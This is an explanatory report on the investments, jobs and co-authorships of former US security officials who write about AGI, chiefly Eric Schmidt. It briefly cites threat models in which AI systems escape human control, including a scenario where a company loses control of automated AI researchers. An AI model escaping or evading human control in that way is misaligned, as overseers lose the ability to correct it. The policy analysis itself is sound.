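# Financial and corporate ties of former officials who write about AGI and national security

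## Who the former officials are and how they are tied to AI companies

Since about 2021, former American national security officials have written many of the books, essays and strategy papers on artificial general intelligence that circulate in Washington. They usually argue that the technology may arrive soon and that the United States must prepare for it or build it first. Some held senior posts in the military, the intelligence agencies or the White House, and others led official advisory bodies. Many of these former officials also own shares in companies with a stake in AI policy, work for those companies, advise them or write with their executives.

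A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway their judgement on a public question, whether or not it does. Many of these authors have one by this definition, but it is much harder to establish whether it has changed anything they wrote.

### AGI and the race to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at them. Definitions vary by author. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects several. The earliest, from a 1997 paper on international security, mentions military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. Two authors who both write that AGI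 is three years away may be predicting different things.

Security officials care about AGI for several reasons, which do not all lead to the same policy. Jim Mitre works at RAND, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the US military. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a laboratory whose new model could do the work of a million elite programmers. His first problem was a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back. The others were a slower shift in the balance of power, amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and instability caused by nations and companies racing to AGI.

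Threat framing is how a text describes who or what poses a danger, how near it is and which responses follow. It includes which of these dangers an author puts first. Moving faster is the natural response if the danger is a Chinese wonder weapon, but it makes the danger worse if the danger is the race itself.

Racing is the policy of developing or deploying AI faster to stay ahead of a rival, usually China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define it more strictly, saying that a country races if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They infer that a racing country has two priorities, which are to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to try to slow its competitors.

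The case for racing, as the two philosophers reconstruct it, needs four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second and fourth assumptions. They also argue that racing would be a mistake even if all four held, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too.

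The first assumption can be true without the rest. Many people outside the companies expect AGI soon, and some of them fear a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published a detailed scenario in 2025 that predicts a US-China race without endorsing one. A claim that AGI is near does not by itself favor a particular company, but companies can gain or lose money from the recommendations that accompany it.

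Those recommendations have reached official documents. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Companies have taken up the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the national security framing throughout the major AI developers' responses to the government's request for advice on that plan. The paper objects that this framing turns ordinary policy choices, on which reasonable people could differ, into questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend.

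### Why a former official's word carries weight

Scholars of international relations call this process securitization. As *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) summarizes the theory, a speaker declares something an existential threat and claims that its urgency justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. To succeed, the speaker must be credible, and the audience must accept the threat and tolerate the emergency measures. People accept such a warning more easily when they have no direct experience to judge it by. A radiologist who uses AI every day has a view of what it can do in radiology, but nobody has comparable experience of a war fought with AGI.

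Former officials are well placed to speak credibly. They have read secret intelligence, so readers tend to assume they know more than they can publish. A general's rank or a White House title impresses editors and congressional staff, and years in government leave former officials with contacts who return their calls. They may also return to government. A former deputy secretary who writes an essay this year could be running a budget in three years, so companies and civil servants have a reason to pay attention now.

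The most advanced AI work happens inside private companies, and an official who left government some years ago may know less about it than a mid-level engineer does. A post at an AI company gives a former official who writes about AI a private interest, but it may also give them better information.

### The kinds of tie

Ownership is the most direct tie. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI and security, has invested in AI and defense companies. A shareholder profits when a company's value rises, and many policies can raise it, including a bigger Pentagon budget for autonomous weapons, lighter rules for AI models, and quicker permits for data centers. An author who owns shares may benefit from a general sense in Washington that AI is urgent, without asking for any particular contract.

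Directors have a legal duty to the organization, and a board seat brings them prestige and often pay. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board, citing his experience in cybersecurity. Directors have reason to want the company to win government contracts and to face rules it can accept.

An author who works for an AI company depends on it for a salary and often holds some of its stock, so the author has a financial interest in whatever the company is lobbying for at the time. The program for *Cracking the Code* (2025), an Aspen Security Forum panel discussion, lists Tarun Chhabra as Anthropic's head of national security, a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former National Security Council official. An article that gave only his Hoover or National Security Council title would leave out his job at Anthropic.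 Former officials from Republican administrations also join AI companies. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team.

AI companies hire former officials to influence policy, but also to protect their secrets from foreign spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence services to counter spying. Former counterintelligence officers hired for this work may never write for the public.

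Consulting ties are harder to see from outside, because consultancies seldom publish their client lists and federal financial disclosure largely stops when an official leaves government. Consultants gain from policies that help their clients. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, co-founded a consultancy after leaving office. Advisory councils are more visible. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a council of eleven former senators and senior officials to find national security uses for AI and deepen the company's partnerships with the public sector, which in practice means government purchases. One member, the former senator Roy Blunt, also sat on the board of a cyber company.

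Some authors have no stake in any company but work at an institute that depends on donors who do. These authors get a job and a research budget. The donors may gain from anything the institute recommends, including rules that favor one developer over its competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made this kind of charge about a White House adviser and the staff he brought in, who had links to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor.

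Institutes answer such charges with disclosure and internal rules. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a note saying that the work was funded by philanthropic gifts and operating income, where to find a full list of donors, and that donors have no influence over findings. The list is useful because anyone can check it. The statement about influence is RAND's own assurance, and it doesn't rule out donors deciding which questions get funded.

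Co-authorship with an AI executive may involve no payment. In January 2025 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They called for stronger export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Such a partnership gives the former official technical expertise and the executive credibility with security hawks.

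AI companies have conflicting interests in that recommendation. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, which helps an American developer like Anthropic, but they also close a large market to chipmakers such as Nvidia. A former official with Nvidia shares and a former official on Anthropic's payroll would have opposite financial interests in the policy, even if both wrote that America must win.

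### How many have made the move

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who have gone to AI companies. It is the best-known attempt at a count and comes from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group in Washington that monitors executive branch appointments. "Revolving door" is the usual term for movement between government posts and the industries that government regulates or buys from.

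Researchers built the list by searching for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and who now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. An employer qualified if its business depended significantly on AI, but not if it merely used AI products. The qualifying employers fell into nine broad categories, including AI model developers, chipmakers, defense firms, lobbying groups, startups, holding companies and consultancies with AI clients.

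The total depends a good deal on those boundaries. The tracker listed 98 people when the Revolving Door Project first published it on August 3, 2026. A week later, it listed more than 100, and its category for venture capital firms had expanded to include other investment firms.

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a companion newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine, and Palantir, a data and defense contractor, three. Those 48 are fewer than half of the people on the list. Some of the officials work directly on national security policy, as Sasha Baker, formerly of the Defense Department and the National Security Council, does at OpenAI. Others have jobs far removed from it, such as a former State Department official who manages a child safety project at Meta.

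The tracker is evidence that officials often move from government to AI companies, but most people on the list have written nothing about AGI, so it is little evidence about those who have. It also misses several of the ties described above because it covers jobs and board seats, not owning shares in an AI company or writing with its chief executive. It includes only one party's officials. The Revolving Door Project follows the people behind Trump's AI policy in a separate tracker called "AI Villains", a title that shows the group's disapproval of them.

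The group says it made the Biden list because it wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, above all in AI policy and procurement. It believes the companies are buying knowledge and access that will help them win contracts, avoid strict rules and get data centers approved faster. It concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have forced some career officials out of government, but says that other employers exist and calls the choice of an AI company "revealing". That choice is a fair reason to ask questions, but it does not show what a given person was hired to do. The group also does not compare the number of people on its list with the number of Biden officials who went to banks, law firms or universities.

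### Influence and selection

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that US-associated actors had constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race with China to superintelligence. According to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many of the prominent people who promote the race "stand to benefit from it directly" through investments, permissive regulation and other forms of influence.

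Even if the former officials do stand to benefit, two quite different things could be happening, and an invented example helps to separate the two.

Suppose a retired general thinks that AI-guided drones are overrated. A drone company puts him on its board and gives him stock, and a year later he publishes an essay that calls for a massive drone program. If he would not have written it without the board seat, the tie had an influence effect, meaning that it changed what he says. He need not be corrupt. He may have spent the year among engineers who believe in the product and come to believe in it too.

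Now suppose the company instead appoints a general who has been calling for more drones for a decade, and she publishes the same essay. The company chose her for opinions she already held, so the tie did not change them. This is a selection effect. Authors can also choose the companies, since anyone who sincerely expects AI to transform warfare has an obvious reason to buy shares in companies that build it.

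A reader who sees only the essay and the board seat cannot tell the two cases apart. Selection still does harm, though. The five doubters have their pensions, but the company's general now has a salary, a staff and invitations to conferences. If Congress hears from her every month and rarely from them, the debate has shifted in favor of drones even though no one has changed their mind.

The same uncertainty applies to the former officials who write about AGI. Their ties may push them toward racing, higher spending and procurement, or they may have held those views anyway. The most useful evidence is a comparison of what an author argued before the investment or job began with what the same author argued afterwards. Recommendations that would cost the author's own company money are also useful evidence, since we would expect few of them under either explanation.

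## Eric Schmidt as commission chair, author and defense investor

Eric Schmidt's career is the best-documented case for that kind of comparison. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011, later chaired two panels that advised the government on defense technology, and has written extensively about AI and war. Journalists and watchdog groups have examined his tax filings, emails and investments for years. Most of what they found concerns military AI and competition with China, although Schmidt has also written about more powerful systems, notably in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote.

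Schmidt became chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016 and, according to Knight (2023), in *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*, did not step away from Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He has therefore had a financial interest in AI for as long as he has advised the Pentagon on it, so for most of that time there is no clean way to compare his views before and after he had a stake. His drone companies allow a better comparison, because the first dates from 2023 and he was already praising drones in public before then.

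### The commission and its $40 billion proposal

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the United States could compete in AI, train a workforce for it, and handle questions of data and ethics. Congress wanted members who knew the industry from inside, and such people usually have a financial interest in it. Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt, who soon became the commission's chairman. The vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Other members included senior executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

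The final report, published in 2021, recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI and warned that even this might be too little. It urged the government to work closely with American companies. It said the country needed to hurry because China was a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and a leader in some.

The commission had an unusually large effect on legislation. CNBC reported in October 2022 that its staff wrote proposals as finished legislative text, and that Congress copied parts of that text word for word into law. The defense bill for 2023 included $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations. Schmidt told an audience in September 2021 that the staff had drafted a hundred pages of legislation for Congress to pass, and he credited them with changing one bill by $200 billion. That figure is his own, and chairmen tend to promote their commissions. But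 The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that the commission's work had heavily influenced the China competition bill then before Congress.

In 2010, while he was running Google, Schmidt told a conference he was shocked to discover that lobbyists wrote so many American laws. When the interviewer suggested that Google was a powerful incumbent too, he answered that Google did not write the laws.

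The report contained much less about limits on AI. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Winters (2022) complained that the commission professed support for privacy and accountability but recommended nothing specific to protect people from harm. The lack of specific protections suited AI companies, although it may also reflect the commission's mandate, which was mostly about competing.

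### Investments during the chairmanship

While Schmidt chaired the commission, he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies, by CNBC's count. The first came five months after his appointment, when he invested in Beacon, a startup that uses AI to manage freight.

The total combines strong ties with weak ones. Schmidt made a handful of the investments directly. The rest came from venture capital firms that he and his family foundation had partly financed, and outside investors in such firms share in the profits but do not usually pick the companies. CNBC took its count from Crunchbase, a commercial database of startup funding, and the count does not show how much Schmidt stood to gain. Not every company on the list would benefit from the commission's advice. A federal research program could greatly help a company that sells AI to the armed forces, but it does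 little for a freight startup.

Schmidt had a stake in at least one such company. Winters lists him as an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military and had won several government contracts. Winters's list of his investments also includes SandboxAQ, an Alphabet spinoff that works on AI and quantum technology; Abacus.AI; Civis Analytics, which he helped found; and a fifth of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw.

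Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that Schmidt's investments were "absolutely a conflict of interest" and, while technically legal, the wrong thing to do. He said that Schmidt could have told the public about them, released his full financial disclosure, or stopped investing in AI until he left the commission. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, thought it was a mistake to put a technology billionaire in charge at all, because the billionaire's solution to any problem would be more money for his investments. Poulson's objection is to whom Congress chose, so it would apply even if Schmidt had bought no shares after 2018.

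A spokesperson for Schmidt replied that he had followed all the rules. People close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a private filing. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law. It noted that his biography on the commission's website mentioned his years at Google, his work on climate change and his philanthropy, but not his AI investments.

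EPIC sued the commission for keeping its meetings and records closed, and a court ordered the commission to open them under the laws that cover advisory committees. Using the records it obtained, EPIC (2021) reported that Schmidt's private ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually about a dozen. Winters wrote the following year that the government had withheld the form in full.

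The two accounts are compatible because Schmidt disclosed his holdings to the government, which withheld them from the public. Ethics officials could check the form for conflicts, but members of the public reading the request for $40 billion could not. The form's length proves little by itself, since someone with a fortune of about $20 billion, as CNBC estimated Schmidt's to be, would have many holdings to list.

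Schmidt publicly disclosed more about his business interests when he testified to a House committee in May 2023 than he had in three years of chairing a federal commission. On the witness form that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published, he wrote that he had numerous investments and was a director, officer or adviser of companies in many industries. He named Hillspire, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense, and made clear that the list was incomplete.

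### Money in a Chinese fund

In 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI as chairman of the commission, a nonprofit that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes its money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an April 2024 report by the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, traced the investment through tax filings. Hillhouse's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers. Hillhouse had led a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition software China's Ministry of Public Security uses. The commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of the competition facing the West.

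The group also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to China in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff to help identify people he might meet there "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission agreed to help. Federal ethics rules bar officials from using government staff for private purposes, so this could have been a violation. The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. But the government blacked out the names, and the emails don't show whether commission staff or Schmidt's own employees did the work. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's questions.

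The Tech Transparency Project presents the investment as a case of saying one thing and doing another, but the investment doesn't explain what Schmidt said. An investor in Chinese AI companies loses money if Washington sanctions them, cuts off their chip supply or blocks American investment in them. Schmidt's financial interest would therefore be in calming American fears of China, yet he spent those years raising them.

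The $17 million investment was also small for Schmidt, at less than 0.1 percent of his $20 billion fortune, and it belonged to a charitable foundation. His many stakes in American AI companies gave him an opposing interest, because the commission argued for public spending on AI mainly by citing competition with China.

However, an investor could profit on both sides, because warnings about China hurt Alibaba only if they lead to restrictions on Chinese companies. Subsidies for American companies may not hurt it at all. Schmidt's recommendations leaned toward such subsidies and light regulation at home. In December 2021 he argued that the United States should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, since rules would slow American companies while China carried on. He later opposed a six-month pause in AI development for the same reason.

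Schmidt was milder about China itself when he visited the country in 2019. According to Tsinghua University's summary of his meeting there with Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, he said the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. The summary comes from his Chinese hosts, but he took a similar position in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he recommended partially separating the two countries' technology industries while continuing to collaborate. A critic could attribute that moderation to the Chinese holdings, though the opinion is also fairly common among people who have run global technology companies.

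### The private successor and "Offset-X"

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that would continue its work. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive, and more than a dozen staff members moved with him. Work joined the board of advisers, as did Thornberry, who had by then left Congress. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt and Henry Kissinger modeled SCSP on a Cold War study group that the Rockefeller family had backed. Bajraktari said that they liked the group's "focus on a competitor", which in SCSP's case was China.

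Congress had created the commission, and a court had made it open its records, but Schmidt himself controlled SCSP. He chaired it, and in 2022 all its money came from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the same nonprofit that had invested in the Hillhouse fund. Because its donor was also its chairman, SCSP's staff could learn what he wanted to hear more directly than staff at most think tanks can. SCSP named its funder, and a person close to Schmidt told CNBC that SCSP had no relationship to his personal investments. CNBC noted that SCSP had not disclosed what those investments were.

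SCSP was one part of a larger network. Winters, citing Politico, wrote that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argued that Schmidt and his proxies had helped shape the law subsidizing American chipmaking, and that companies in his portfolio could benefit. Some critics on the political right agree with the privacy groups about him. *Eric Schmidt Inc*, a report from the conservative Bull Moose Project, accuses him of building an "oligarch-style empire" to influence public policy. These critics describe access and money, but say less about whether Schmidt would have argued differently without his investments.

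The main contribution of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to military thinking was a strategy called Offset-X. The name recalls three earlier "offset" strategies, in which the United States used better technology to make up for an adversary's other strengths. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022), an SCSP report, predicted that the United States would face a new kind of warfare before 2030. It argued that China was determined to use AI and other new technologies to erode or leapfrog American military strength, and that the American military was too slow to replace a small number of expensive systems with many cheaper ones. The report said it was not "an acquisition wish list", but SCSP staff wanted it to form the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy.

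Schmidt and Work presented the strategy to a general audience in *How to Stop the Next World War*, published in The Atlantic in December 2022. They wrote that war between great powers would become much more likely during the decade, that the best deterrent was for the American military to regain its technological superiority, and that little time was left. They argued that this would require developing and deploying military AI quickly.

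The essay opens with the two men's first meeting, in a Pentagon conference room in 2016. It describes Schmidt as a former Silicon Valley executive who headed the Defense Innovation Board and Work as the deputy secretary of defense at the time, and says they later worked together at SCSP. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* reported financial and corporate ties that the magazine had not disclosed. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, was investing in AI products for the military, and Work was chairman of the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, which sells AI for national security missions. Responsible Statecraft opposes the American military dominance that the essay defends, and "advertorial" is a harsh word for a strategy that SCSP had already published. But its point about disclosure is sound, and The Atlantic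 did not respond to its request for comment.

Work had the more direct tie, because he chaired a company whose business was with government, while Schmidt's investments were spread over many industries. Almost any program to speed up the Pentagon's buying of AI would have benefited SparkCognition. But Work was already revising American strategy for competition with China and Russia as a Pentagon official in 2016. If the two authors remember that period correctly, he believed the essay's main argument by then. SparkCognition probably chose him partly for his views, his contacts or both. The Atlantic's readers still needed to know about his job there, which they could not have guessed from the magazine's description of him as "the 32nd U.S. deputy secretary of defense."

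### The essay with General Milley

Schmidt's next co-author from the Pentagon was Mark Milley, a retired Army general who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023. In the Foreign Affairs essay *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) argued that autonomous weapons and algorithms would dominate future wars and that American forces were unprepared for them.

Much of their case was about cost. They wrote that a simple drone might cost $500 and that ten of them could disable a $10 million Russian tank. Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, while Israel and the United States spent more than $2 billion stopping it.

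Milley and Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to replace ten-year procurement cycles with shorter contracts and to buy from more companies. Five large contractors received over 30 percent of the Defense Department's contract money in 2022, while companies backed by venture capital received less than one percent of its contracts in 2023. Milley and Schmidt thought these shares should be far more equal. They doubted that traditional contractors would design the next generation of small, cheap drones, and expected it to come from startups with government support, as it had in Ukraine. They also called for smaller, more independent military units and better training with drones and AI.

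The essay also warns that AI warfare could endanger humanity in the worst case, and that AI models in war games tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear war. It criticizes Israel for using an AI program with little human oversight to choose targets in Gaza. It supports talks with China about the risks, and it calls for military AI to stay under human command and be tested continuously. These requirements would cost a weapons company money, but the essay describes them so generally that it is hard to estimate how much.

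Foreign Affairs disclosed more than The Atlantic had. Directly after the passage on startups, it noted in parentheses that Schmidt "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies". The disclosure is well placed, because his investments bear on that passage more than any other. But the wording is vague enough to describe a small stake in a radar manufacturer, and neither that sentence nor his biography in the magazine mentions that he had launched a drone company the year before.

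The company was no longer a secret. *Merops (weapon)*, an encyclopedia entry on its main product, cites a June 2024 Forbes report that Schmidt was testing military drones in a wealthy Silicon Valley suburb. It also cites a November 2025 report that Ukraine had been using the product for more than 18 months. If the later report is correct, Schmidt's company had drones in the war before he and Milley presented that war as a model.

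People who heard about the essay on the radio learned even less. In the NPR interview transcribed in MTPR's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future* (2024), the host introduced Schmidt as the former head of Google, and nobody mentioned his investments. Schmidt asked why the military could not spend five or ten percent of its budget on completely new things. Near the end, he asked how the United States would deal with "a thousand cheap drones" flying over one of its bases, a problem his company was already building technology to address.

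### The drone companies

Schmidt met Ukrainian officials in 2022 and founded his first drone company the following year. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* describes how he quietly launched it as White Stork to build attack drones. The Ukrainians told him they more urgently needed a cheap way to shoot down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia was sending in waves to explode on their targets. The company renamed itself Project Eagle in February 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026. Its team includes Will Roper, a former Pentagon innovation chief. Its best-known product, Merops, launches a three-foot interceptor drone from a truck. According to DroneLife (2026), Merops has reportedly intercepted thousands of Shaheds in Ukraine.

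Schmidt's exact holdings are hard to establish. Press reports call him the founder or backer of these companies, but UAS Vision's *Ukraine and Eric Schmidt’s Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* describes a network of companies that seems designed to limit public visibility. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, also wrote about undisclosed connections behind the business.

The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) names Schmidt as chief executive of another company, Swift Beat. On July 3, 2025, he signed the memorandum with Ukraine's defense minister in Denmark, in the presence of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Under the agreement, Swift Beat would supply drones to Ukraine as a priority and at cost, with hundreds of thousands planned for 2025 and more for 2026. Bloomberg's *Ukraine Signs Deal With US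 Drone Producer Swift Beat* (Kudrytski, 2025) adds that production would include long-range attack and surveillance drones as well as interceptors. Because the agreement is a memorandum, these numbers are targets, not deliveries.

American purchases began after drones crossed into Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025. The Army bought 50 Merops systems for a joint exercise with the two countries, according to *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), an article from the Army's own innovation office. The Army also borrowed about $6 million worth of equipment from Perennial Autonomy. A Pentagon counter-drone task force then awarded the company $5.2 million for a second product, a small quadcopter called Bumblebee.

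A much larger order followed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Army had bought 13,000 Merops within about eight days. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*, which quotes Driscoll, gives a price of roughly $15,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed. At that price, the order would have cost about $195 million. Driscoll expected the price to fall on larger orders.

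In May 2026 the task force gave Perennial Autonomy a contract for Merops, Bumblebee and a strike drone called Hornet. The Pentagon can spend at most $500 million under the contract over three years, and Army Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026) and other outlets used that maximum in their headlines. Janes (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had not yet ordered anything under the contract. Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that Merops became a program of record in October, meaning it has an established place in the Army's plans and budget. The process took 142 days. A Schmidt-backed startup was also among the winners of a Pentagon drone competition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

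By late 2026, two years after Milley and Schmidt recommended that the Pentagon buy cheap drones quickly from young companies, it was doing so from Schmidt's own company. That doesn't mean the essay caused the sales. Hepburn attributes the first purchase to an urgent request from American commanders in Europe, after which the Army watched live demonstrations of Merops. An Army publicity article would be unlikely to mention any lobbying. Still, the incursions and the war with Iran would have created demand for cheap interceptors even if Schmidt had not written the essay.

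### Whether the advocacy came first

The dates of Schmidt's drone advocacy and of his drone companies can be set side by side.

| Date | What Schmidt argued | His drone companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Back from a trip to Ukraine, he praises its use of drones | None known |
| October to December 2022 | SCSP calls for many cheaper weapons, and The Atlantic publishes his essay on Offset-X | None known |
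| 2023 | Tells Congress that AI is at the center of competition with China | Launches White Stork |
| February 2024 | | White Stork becomes Project Eagle |
| August 2024 | With Milley, calls for cheap drones from startups | Merops is in use in Ukraine |
| July 2025 | | Swift Beat agrees to supply Ukraine at cost |
| September 2025 | SCSP updates Offset-X, with Schmidt still its chair | Swift Beat and Project Eagle are both active |
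| 2026 | | Perennial Autonomy sells Merops to the US Army |

Some months before he started White Stork, Schmidt spoke at a press event for SCSP's first report, which the Project for Media and National Security hosted at George Washington University. He said that the Ukrainians "seem to be very good at using drones" and that their technology industry had made a real contribution to the war. The timing supports the usual defense of Schmidt, which is that he puts money into things he already believes in.

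His defenders can add that he knows the field firsthand. UAS Vision reports that he has visited Ukrainian production sites and test ranges and funded D3, a Ukrainian program for startups. He changed his company's product because Ukrainian officials told him he was building the wrong thing. An author who only read about the war would have been less likely to learn that. Knight, who raised questions about his industry ties, also thought he might be uniquely well placed to understand what the Pentagon needed.

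The sales to Ukraine at cost also count in his favor, since a man mainly after money would probably not start there. But the sales also build a combat record, which is worth a great deal to an arms company. Hepburn cites Merops's performance in Ukraine as a reason for buying it, and in the Office of Senator Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract*, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee praises it as "battle-tested".

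Schmidt also had financial ties when he made the earlier statements. He had no known drone company in 2022, but he did have interests in Rebellion Defense and Innovation Endeavors' military investments, and he would have gained from a general rise in spending on military AI. The dates rule out only the narrower claim that owning drone companies first persuaded him of the value of drones.

In 2022, Schmidt spoke about the importance of drones and of cheaper weapons generally. By 2024 he was recommending specific changes to procurement that would help venture-backed drone startups, and he owned one, White Stork. Ownership may have sharpened his views, but so may two years of watching how slowly the Pentagon bought things. Milley put his name to the same recommendations, and SCSP had complained about the military's dependence on a few expensive systems before White Stork existed.

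The companies give Schmidt a financial reason not to change his mind. If cheap interceptors worked badly against Chinese drones, he would be among the first to know, but saying so would lose him money.

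## AI strategy papers written with company executives

Schmidt has also written about AI strategy with people who run AI companies, as have other former officials. Co-authorship gives an executive unusual control over a text, even when no one is paid. Every author has to accept the whole text, so an executive can remove a proposal that would hurt the company without readers ever learning that someone made it.

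### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Schmidt published a national security strategy for superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt was the only one of the three with government experience. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers and sold AI software to the military.

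*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has valuable civilian uses but can also kill on a huge scale. It draws its policies from the Cold War and groups them under deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Deterrence is the most original part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve one another. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If the company lost control of them, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, its government might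 gain weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, such as a way to find submarines or a reliable missile shield. Rival governments would lose in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

The authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government could start by spying on a rival's project and secretly spoiling its training runs. It could then disable a data center's power plant with a cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The authors say they are describing a situation that largely exists already, not advocating attacks. They want governments to make the standoff more stable by telling rivals in advance what would provoke a response and by building data centers far from cities.

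The nonproliferation measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* are aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. The paper treats advanced AI chips like uranium and says governments should track them and stop smuggling. It also says companies should guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. To keep the United States competitive, it recommends that the country adopt military AI, make its own advanced chips in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and prepare for the effects of automation.

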